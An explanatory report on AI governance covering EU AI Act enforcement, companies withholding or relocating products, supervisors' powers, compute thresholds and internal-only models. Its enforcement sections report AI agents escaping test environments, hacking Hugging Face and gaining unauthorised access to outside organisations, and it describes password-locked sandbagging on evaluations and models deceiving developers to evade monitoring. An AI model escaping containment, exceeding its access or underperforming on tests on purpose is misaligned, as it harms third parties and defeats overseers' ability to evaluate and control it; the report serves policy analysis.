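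Many more summaries appeared around the time enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39, including some from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The timing suggests the prospect of enforcement mattered more to large developers than the duty itself, although some may have needed the year to prepare.

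The lab, where Blankvoort and Pandit also work, graded 38 of the summaries. Most got a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Many developers said they had used Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, but didn't say which version, so readers can't tell which pages the model learned from. No developer listed the websites it had crawled itself, although the template asks for them. Some summaries were so hard to find that the researchers came across them by accident.

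The lab thought that 20 models still lacked a summary, but the count depends on what qualifies as a separate model. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which may not need its own if it is only a modified version of Luna. Google wrote one summary for a family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral wrote separate ones that often showed important differences between models in the same family.

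The lab found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. Others, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, had recently released capable models without publishing one, perhaps because they have few European users to lose.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. If the next summaries are more detailed, that will be evidence that enforcement works in the EU. To see whether the EU standard has spread, one would have to check whether the same companies also give more detail in California.

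## Have AI companies withheld, altered or moved products to avoid rules?

AI companies have often delayed, but eventually released, products in markets with stricter rules. Publicly known cases of companies moving an activity to escape a rule are rarer. The clearest involve self-driving cars, users' contracts and rented chips, and none involves a leading AI laboratory moving its headquarters.

### Products withheld from Europe

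In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal Llama models in the EU because the regulatory environment there was unpredictable. Llama is Meta's family of downloadable models, and multimodal models handle images as well as text. A month earlier, Ireland's Data Protection Commission had asked Meta to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, so the obstacle seems to have been privacy law rather than the AI Act.

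When Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, it made the text-only models available in Europe. Its licence did not allow people living in the EU or companies based there to use the multimodal models, which also process images, but people in the EU could still use products that companies elsewhere built on them. The Llama 4 licence contained the same restriction in April 2025, and it applied to every Llama 4 model because all of them were multimodal. Meta began training on Europeans' public posts the following month.

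Apple has held back AI features from European iPhones twice. In June 2024 it announced a delay to Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to let rivals' products work with theirs. The features reached European iPhones at the end of March 2025, about five months after American ones.

The second delay concerns Siri AI, a new version of Apple's voice assistant. Apple announced in June 2026 that European iPhones and iPads would not get it with the year's new software, but that Macs and the Vision Pro headset would (*Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*). Apple said EU regulators had accepted none of its proposals for supporting other companies' assistants safely. A European Commission spokesman replied that Apple "was simply unable to develop interoperability solutions" that met EU privacy and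 security standards (quoted in Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*).

Critics doubt Apple's explanation. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) calls it a pretext, arguing that Apple could have offered a reduced version, as Google does with Gemini, and that Siri AI was probably unfinished and lacked support for many languages. *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that critics see a deliberate attempt to pressure the EU.

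Apple withheld Siri AI on the iPhone and iPad, whose operating systems the Commission has designated under the Digital Markets Act, but not on the Mac or Vision Pro, whose systems it has not designated. This partly supports Apple's account, because unfinished software would not explain the pattern. But the pattern doesn't show that Apple had no lawful way to release Siri AI, and a company that finds a rule burdensome may also want its customers to blame the rule. Apple also left out China, according to Chen (2026), in *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*, and the Digital Markets Act can't explain that decision.

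Apple gave no date for a European release (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). Its chief executive, Tim Cook, spoke by video on 30 June with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy. The launch was still blocked afterwards, according to *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026). In the autumn, Heute's *Apple-KI* (2026) described the negotiations as stalled. By early November, a mobiFlip headline called the outlook "optimistic", but the European release had still not happened.

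Other delays have been shorter. Google launched its chatbot Bard in much of the world in May 2023 and in the EU that July, after questions from the Irish privacy authority. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks that spring, after an order from the Italian privacy authority, and brought it back with an age check and clearer privacy information.

A company can also leave a market permanently. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who model AI regulation as a game between governments and companies, expect this when complying or adapting the product would be too expensive. Their example is Google, which left China rather than comply with its censorship laws. Most companies have evidently decided that the European market is worth the cost of adapting.

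Privacy and competition law explain most of these European delays. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply, so they have had little chance to cause withdrawals.

### Blocking by country, and by nationality

In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, were making sexualised images of real people without their consent. X said that Grok's account on the network would stop editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users worldwide. It said it would also block users from generating images of real people in swimwear or underwear, but only in countries where this was illegal.

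The country-based block is a form of product splitting that filters by the user's location, but the harm falls on the person in the picture. If a user in a country without such a law makes an image of a woman in Manchester, a block on British users does not protect her.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation two days before X announced these changes. The European Commission opened its own later that month, partly to establish whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service in the EU. Switching a function off afterwards does not show whether X had done so. EU legislators then used the July amendment to the AI Act to ban AI systems that make such images.

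Splitting a product is much harder when a rule depends on who the users are instead of where they are. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to switch off both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

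An internet address can show roughly where a user is, but not the user's nationality. *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the shutdown to this problem, since Anthropic could not divide a shared cloud service by nationality. The restriction on foreigners therefore affected Americans too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. Companies that build such checks will be able to split their products by nationality the next time a government makes this kind of order.

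Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, though the order gave no details. The company said the technique had exposed only minor, previously known software flaws. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the government lifted the export controls less than three weeks later and that access began to return on 1 July.

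### Uber's move to Arizona

On 14 December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit California required for testing them. Uber argued that it did not need one because a person monitored each car from behind the wheel, so the cars did not meet California's definition of autonomous. A week later the state revoked the registrations of 16 cars. The next day Uber sent the cars by truck to Arizona, which required no such permit and whose governor publicly welcomed the company.

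On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The governor suspended Uber's tests eight days later, and Uber closed its Arizona programme that May.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, found that the immediate cause was that the test driver was looking at her phone instead of the road. It also criticised Uber's weak safety procedures and poor oversight of its drivers, and listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing among the contributing factors.

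Herzberg might still have died if Uber had stayed in California, because a California permit would not have made the driver pay attention. It would have required Uber to report how often its drivers had to take over from the software, which might have drawn attention to problems earlier. Uber was able to meet the permit requirement and obtained a California permit in March 2017, but it continued testing in Arizona.

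Uber's move also shifted the risk of its tests from people in San Francisco to people in Tempe. When a bank books the same loan in another subsidiary, by contrast, the borrower stays the same. Uber's relocation was therefore only partly regulatory arbitrage in the narrow sense.

### Facebook's change of contracts

Facebook's case fits the narrow definition better. Until 2018, its users outside the United States and Canada had contracts with Facebook Ireland, a subsidiary it had set up partly for tax reasons. The GDPR, the EU privacy law that took effect on 25 May 2018, covers data that a company processes in connection with an establishment in the EU, even if the person the data is about lives elsewhere. A user in Brazil could therefore have come under the GDPR through a contract with Facebook Ireland.

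In April 2018 Facebook confirmed that it would move the contracts of about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America to its American parent. These users would keep using the same service. Facebook said it would apply the same privacy protections everywhere and was making the change because EU law required particular wording in its privacy notices.

Even if Facebook kept that promise in full, a Brazilian user could no longer rely on the Irish authority to enforce the GDPR, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. This is close to supervisory arbitrage, because the company's written promises stayed similar while the supervision behind them changed. A company can publicly commit to level up and also make that commitment harder to enforce.

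### Renting restricted chips abroad

For several years, American export controls have stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips. For most of that time, the controls applied mainly to shipping the chips and much less to using them remotely, so a Chinese developer could rent chips in a data centre in a country such as Malaysia and train its model there. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding data to train a model on rented servers.

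Locating the chips outside China was a way to escape a rule on equipment, and it was often lawful. The developer, the model and the type of chip could all stay the same.

The United States has now extended the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. It is too early to measure the effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented chips. If so, Moonshot has relied heavily on those chips to develop its models.

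This response resembles the EU AI Act's rule on output. In both cases, legislators saw that companies could avoid a rule by moving machines, so the EU tied its rule to where someone uses the output and the United States tied its rule to the customer's nationality, both of which are harder to change.

### Choosing a supervisor inside the EU

A company can sometimes choose its supervisor while staying under the same law. Under the GDPR, a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the privacy authority of the country where it has its main European establishment. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok have theirs in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads most cases against them.

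In early 2023 OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so any national data protection authority could act against it, and Italy's did. In February 2024 OpenAI made its new Irish company responsible for European users' data, and the Irish authority became its lead supervisor. OpenAI had ordinary reasons to choose Dublin, including the city's many technology workers. Nothing public shows that it went there for a gentler regulator, though a company with that motive would have made the same move.

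The claim that the Irish authority is gentler is disputed. Lancieri and colleagues write that technology companies have captured it to prevent enforcement of the GDPR. But it has imposed some of the largest privacy fines in Europe, including €1.2 billion on Meta in 2023.

The history of those fines partly supports the critics. Other national authorities can object to a draft decision, and the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, can overrule the lead authority. In December 2020 Ireland proposed to fine WhatsApp at most €50 million, and after the board intervened in 2021 the fine was €225 million. In the €1.2 billion case, Ireland proposed no fine, but the board required one. "Capture" still seems too strong a word, at least for AI, because the Irish authority asked Meta to pause its training plans in 2024 and went to court that summer to stop X from training Grok on Europeans'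 posts.

The board also limits what a company can gain by choosing a lenient lead authority, although it can do little about investigations that the lead authority never finishes. The AI Act removes the choice for general-purpose models, because the European Commission enforces the rules for them centrally.

Companies may also be able to choose the country in which they test high-risk systems. The Act requires member states to provide regulatory sandboxes, schemes in which a company tests an AI system for a limited time under an authority's supervision before selling it. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, examined the 27 countries' preparations as of June 2025 and warned that different national approaches could lead to "sandbox arbitrage" by companies.

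If one country's sandbox treated the memo-drafting agent of Ostrander, the invented bank, as a preparatory tool and another's treated it as high-risk, Ostrander would rather test it in the first. Testing there could also help Ostrander in other countries, because the Act requires authorities to take a positive view of companies' sandbox exit reports. The Act also protects companies from its fines if they follow the agreed test plan in good faith.

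Ahern gives several reasons why companies may not want to join a regulatory sandbox. A sandbox can't relax the law, and completing one doesn't create a legal presumption that the system complies. Companies may also worry about confidentiality. Countries want to attract AI businesses, which gives them a reason to make their schemes welcoming. Ahern describes arbitrage between these schemes as a risk but reports no company that has done it.

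### Staying put and changing the label

A company might also avoid the AI Act without changing what its product does. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, call this "avoision", a mixture of avoidance and evasion. They include only conduct that obeys the letter of the Act, defeats its purpose and saves the company money. They sort it by how much of the Act the company escapes:

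| Aim | Examples |
|---|---|
| Fall outside the Act | Put a person or simple software between the AI and its users, or keep the system abroad and send only a processed result to the EU |
| Qualify for an exemption | Describe commercial work as scientific research, or release a model as "open source" while withholding what others need to use it |
| Enter a lighter category | Present a teaching product as a general-purpose model, choose tests that make a model look weak, or shift duties to customers |

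They compare this with seed companies' response to EU rules on genetically modified crops. Some producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that did not count as genetically modified.

Ostrander would probably be most tempted by what Yew and colleagues call a human wrapper. The scoring model runs in New York, an employee there reads the score, and Frankfurt receives only the word "approve" or "refuse". Ostrander could argue that Frankfurt is using the employee's decision, not the AI's output. The argument is weakest if the employee follows the score every time, and people tend to rely too much on a computer's advice. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the Act's recital on foreign systems was written to prevent circumvention, but think the argument remains open.

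The suggestion that a system might not count as AI if it only gives advice is less convincing, because the Act's definition expressly includes systems that produce recommendations. Presenting a teaching product as a general-purpose model would also be risky if the Commission keeps its draft position that one listed function can make a whole system high-risk. A company that sold only the underlying model would have a better case, because the heavier duties would then fall on the business that turned it into a teaching product.

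Other methods exploit numerical limits. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and such models attract extra duties. A developer could train a large model and use it to teach a smaller one that stays under the limit but performs almost as well. The Act's recitals partly anticipate this by counting the computing used to generate synthetic training data. Yew and colleagues also describe how a developer could train a model to do badly on a test unless the prompt contains a password, much as Volkswagen's software reduced its cars' emissions during inspections. This would be hard to defend as mere avoidance because it deliberately deceives the regulator.

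Customers could use similar methods. A business that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. To avoid those duties, it might change the system's behaviour through written instructions instead of further training and argue that it had modified nothing, even if the result was the same.

Because the Act was new, Yew and colleagues found little documentation of companies doing these things and relied largely on examples from other fields. No court had yet interpreted the relevant provisions. The taxonomy is best read as a list of places for enforcers to look. It also shows how much a company could achieve without moving anything across a border, which is another possible explanation for why so few relocations are visible.

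### Threats to leave

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI has since opened European offices and signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large models, arguing in part that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, answered that moving would achieve nothing, because the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. The governor vetoed the bill for other reasons, so nobody could test the prediction. California passed a narrower law on frontier developers in 2025, and OpenAI published a framework to comply with it.

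By Wiener's reasoning, moving a headquarters doesn't help a company avoid a law that covers any product sold in the jurisdiction. Withholding the product does avoid the law, but the company loses revenue from customers there. Apple's delay is therefore a more credible form of pressure than a threat to move an office, because Apple can carry it out at a tolerable cost and reverse it later.

Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the fear of losing AI development to less regulated countries mainly serves companies that want less oversight, and that clear rules attract investment by reducing uncertainty. That may be true of some rules, but private AI investment is nearly ten times greater in the United States than in the EU, according to Toma (2026) in *You Can’t Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*. The gap doesn't prove that European rules drive investors away, because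 the United States also has more computing power and larger technology companies. However, it makes it hard to claim that regulation has attracted AI investment to Europe so far.

Austria tried to use European law to attract Anthropic in June 2026, after the order that shut down the company's models. Its state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to Virkkunen proposing that the EU explore hosting Anthropic. He offered "legal certainty, market access, capital and a set of values that suits this company", according to The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026). Pröll did not explain how this would work and accepted that people would doubt it was possible. Anthropic did not immediately comment.

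Austria offered Anthropic protection from sudden orders, but the move would take the company towards stricter written rules, whereas companies are usually predicted to move towards looser ones. Anthropic already has to obey the AI Act for the models it sells in Europe, so moving might add few duties under that law.

Europe probably could not provide that protection. *Österreich will Anthropic in die EU locken* (2026) rated the chances of a move as low. Toma points out that a laboratory in Europe would still depend on American chips and cloud companies, and estimates that the United States controls about three-quarters of the world's computing power for frontier AI. The US government could pressure the company through any of these suppliers. An order like the one in June could also stop a developer from transferring its models to European staff.

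### Which responses appear most often?

| Response | Cases | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal or delay | Multimodal Llama, Apple Intelligence, Siri AI, Bard, ChatGPT in Italy, Google in China, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Four of the seven ended within a year |
| Product splitting | Grok's country-based block | An EU investigation and a ban in the amended AI Act |
| Relocation | Uber's tests, Facebook's contracts, Chinese developers' computing | A fatal crash, weaker oversight of users' data, a wider US rule |

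Withdrawal is the most common response on this list, although two of the seven cases followed a direct government order. Some withdrawals are also hard to distinguish from splitting, because Apple still offered Siri AI on European Macs and Meta still released text-only models.

The count is a poor measure of how common each response is, because companies have different reasons to publicise them. A company that withholds a popular product has to explain why, and may gain by blaming the law. Small differences between versions attract less attention, so splitting is probably much more common than one case suggests. A company that relocates to escape a rule has good reason not to publicise the move.

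The relocations on the list became public because they were unusually visible. Uber's cars were on public streets, and Facebook had to change the terms of service for 1.5 billion people. Customers would not see a developer move a training run or a risky experiment to a foreign subsidiary. A count of moves would also miss a company that chose the lightly regulated place from the start. To find either kind of case, an investigator would need the developer's internal records, including those on other locations it had considered.

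## Who supervises frontier AI companies, and what falls outside their reach?

No single authority supervises every part of a frontier AI company, meaning one that develops the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission has the strongest powers, but they apply most clearly to models that companies offer in the EU. California's law also covers models that a company keeps for its own use, but its fines are much smaller, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models were too small to meet the law's definition.

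### One developer and its authorities

Dunmore is a hypothetical company in San Francisco that trains frontier models and sells access to them in the United States, the EU and Britain. Its revenue last year was $5 billion. Its legal duties depend mainly on where it offers its models and how much computation it used to train them. Laws measure this computation in operations, or single steps of arithmetic.

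| Authority | What triggers a duty | What the company must disclose, and to whom | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through its AI Office | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU; safety duties normally start above 10²⁵ operations | Safety framework, risk reports and serious incidents to the AI Office; training-data summary to the public | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; removal from the market |
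| California (SB 53) | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Safety framework and model reports to the public; incidents and internal risks to the Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Similar to California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Safety framework to the public; incidents to an office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
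| US federal government | No general trigger | Whatever a particular order requires | Depends on the order |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | Whatever the company agrees to share | None |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Security assessment and details of the algorithm, for services that could influence public opinion | Suspension or blocking, and fines under other laws |

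The EU could fine Dunmore up to $150 million, while California could fine it $1 million for each violation, or 0.02% of its revenue.

The British institute is part of the government's science and technology department. It tests models, often before release, under agreements with the companies. It does not license them, and it cannot force a developer to hand over a model or delay a launch. Dunmore could refuse a test without breaking any law, though it would lose the institute's help in finding faults.

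China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, exclude companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. Dunmore, OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell there, so the Chinese authority has little power over them. If Dunmore offered its chatbot there from servers abroad, the authority could have it blocked.

### The AI Office's first requests

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, require a company to reduce a risk, impose fines, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). It prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and to use these powers when talking is not enough. A company can be fined just for refusing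 a request for information (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

A Commission spokesman told Borak (2026) that the AI Office sent its first formal requests in August to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, asking about safety, security and how they train their models. Mätzler reports that developers of the most advanced models got extra questions and that the AI Office opened a channel for whistleblowers. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed in a speech on 14 October that the office "has started enforcing these rules" (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

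By then the AI Office had more urgent incidents to deal with. During the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. On 11 September a European Commission spokesman said that the EU could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission convened its scientific panel of independent experts on 9 October to discuss such incidents.

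Constantin reported that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the office asked for more in November, including the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

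The office has few people for this work. Agence Europe reported before the new powers took effect that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030. Pour Demain and other groups also warned EU leaders in an open letter, which Uuk summarises, that the most demanding duties depend on what companies report about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to check companies' claims about computation and test results. At present, if Dunmore reported a model as just under the threshold, the AI Office might struggle to prove otherwise.

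### What the Code of Practice asks for

In a few lines, the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks (roughly, risks of large-scale harm), report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Code of Practice, which most leading American developers have signed, explains how to do this.

A developer can rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act until the EU adopts formal technical standards, but the Code is not a law. If Dunmore signed the Code and then ignored it, the Commission could fine the company only for breaking the Act itself, though it could consider Dunmore's commitments under the Code when setting the fine.

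Under the safety chapter, Dunmore would first write a framework that describes the risk levels it watches for and what it will do if a model reaches them. For each model, it would have to study at least four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It would test the model, normally with help from independent evaluators, and decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. It would also have to protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft and send the AI Office a report before release.

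The Code does not set a maximum level of risk. Dunmore would write and apply its own criteria, and it would not need the AI Office's permission to release the model. The office could object to the criteria or the evidence, but probably only after the launch.

Deadlines for reporting a serious incident depend on the harm. A company has two days if its model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The first reports have been incomplete. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report about an incident in May. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

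Developers have longer, until August 2027, to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance (Brinsa, 2026, *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*).

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Dunmore is a large frontier developer, so it must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. When Dunmore releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report on the model, including a summary of its risk assessment.

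Dunmore must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring also counts, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company's servers and injured nobody might therefore not count. If Dunmore had an incident like the Hugging Face breach, it might have to report it to Brussels within five days but not to its own state.

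New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The new AI office will be housed in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks.

These two laws differ mostly in strictness, so Dunmore could write one framework and use the shorter deadline for both states.

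### Could Washington override the states?

Congress can override state laws, but it has so far declined to do so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump directed the Justice Department by executive order to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself.

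A draft bill that circulated in the House of Representatives in June 2026 threatens SB 53 and the RAISE Act more directly. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), it would override state laws on AI development for three years but still let states regulate how people deploy and use AI. Both state laws regulate developers, so the bill would probably suspend most of their requirements. Companies would then lose their clearest legal duties for models they don't sell.

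Another bill, proposed in September by Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, would create a federal supervisor, the AI Safety Board, in the Department of Commerce. The board could set enforceable standards and fine companies up to $250,000 per violation per day. At that top rate, the fine for a single violation would equal California's maximum after four days. As of October, the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote.

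Until Congress acts, federal oversight consists largely of voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, and orders on particular matters. One such order made Anthropic switch off two models in June 2026. It relied on export controls, which are meant to keep technology from foreigners rather than to check whether a model is safe for Americans.

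### Which models do the compute thresholds catch?

The EU's threshold for safety duties is a tenth of California's. The EU also has a much lower threshold, about 10²³ operations, above which the Commission generally treats a model that can produce text, images or video as general-purpose. The next table applies these thresholds to three models that Dunmore might offer in both places.

| Operations used in training | EU | California |
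|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10²⁴ | Documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary | No duties for this model |
| 6 × 10²⁵ | The same, plus safety duties | No duties for this model |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | The same, plus safety duties | Covered |

The two laws also count computation differently. California adds up the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material changes. The EU counts all of this plus the computation a developer uses to generate artificial training data. Suppose Dunmore uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 5 × 10²⁵ to have an older model write training examples for it. The EU's total is 1.3 × 10²⁶. California's definition does not mention generated data, so Dunmore could argue that its total is 8 × 10²⁵ and that the law does not cover the model.

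In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, wrote on X that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). He clarified that the figure includes the training that follows a model's first, general stage (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong, 2026). California also counts that later training, so most of these models seem to fall outside its definition of a frontier model.

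Vladimir Nesov replied to the post that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10²⁶, and probably Opus 5.5 too. Nesov guessed that the smaller Opus models, versions 4.5 to 4.8, were below it. If so, SB 53 required Anthropic to publish a report on Fable but not on Opus 4.8. The EU's safety duties would cover both if Opus 4.8 used more than 10²⁵. That seems likely for such a capable model, but McCandlish's statement does not establish it.

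Anthropic remains a frontier developer under California's SB 53 as long as it has trained at least one model above the compute threshold. A competitor that matched Fable with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and had never used more to train any model, would have no obligations under the law.

This could soon happen, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Nesov supposes that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods discovered since then are about three times as efficient. A new model of the same quality would need

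3 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3 = 10²⁶ operations,

which is exactly California's threshold. Any further improvement would take it below. Efficiency would have to rise another tenfold before the model escaped the EU's threshold. These inputs are guesses, but a fixed threshold will catch fewer models of a given ability as efficiency improves, whatever the exact figures.

Legislators anticipated some of this. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but the legislature would have to make any change. The European Commission can change the threshold itself, and can also designate a model below 10²⁵ as posing systemic risk, for example because of its abilities or number of users.

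OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A more efficient training method lowers the loss, so this measure would catch an improvement that a compute threshold misses. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), supports sharing such data but points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ a lot in ability. No law uses loss as a threshold, and a supervisor would need access to the company's own measurements to apply such a threshold.

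### Models that nobody sells

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Many employees doubted that their strongest models were safe to release. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

The summer's incidents support Anthropic's point because they happened during tests inside the companies. Developers also use unreleased models to write code and run experiments, which gives the models access to important systems. Anthropic had three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 凤凰网, and the November model scored well above its best released model.

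SB 53 is triggered mainly by training a model, so it also covers internal deployment, in which a developer uses a model within the company without offering it to customers. Dunmore must explain in its framework how it manages the risks of using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months. The public does not see these summaries, and the law does not require the state to test a model or check the company's work. These duties would not apply to a powerful internal model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

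It is disputed whether the EU's AI Act covers internal models. The Commission told Soares that the safety duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". That rule works well for a model the company later sells. If Dunmore plans to release a model in the EU next spring, it should be assessing the model's risks now, during training.

The argument is much weaker for a model that Dunmore never intends to sell. Under the Act, a developer becomes a provider only by placing a model on the market or putting a system into service. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before that point. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing, because the Act regulates products. Constantin reports that lawyers think the exclusion puts the tests at OpenAI and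 Anthropic out of reach.

The Commission could make two arguments in reply. The weaker one is that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model that hacks a real company is operating in those conditions. But the Act seems to mean planned trials outside a laboratory, not accidental escapes. The stronger argument is that OpenAI and Anthropic already sell other models in the EU. The Commission could ask whether they assessed the risks of those models properly, and the incidents would be evidence that they had not. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the case similarly told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

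Under a recital, which guides interpretation of the Act, a model counts as outside the market if its developer uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and if people's rights are not affected. If Dunmore uses an unreleased model to check customers' requests to its public chatbot for signs of misuse, the model is arguably essential to the service, so the Act may cover it. If the model only designs experiments for Dunmore's researchers, the Act probably does not cover it, even if it is far more capable and has access to more of Dunmore's computers.

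So if Dunmore cancels a European launch because the model seems too dangerous, it may then have fewer duties to the AI Office, even though its staff still use the model every day. A company that keeps a model internal for commercial reasons, such as getting a lead in research, might have the same reduced duties.

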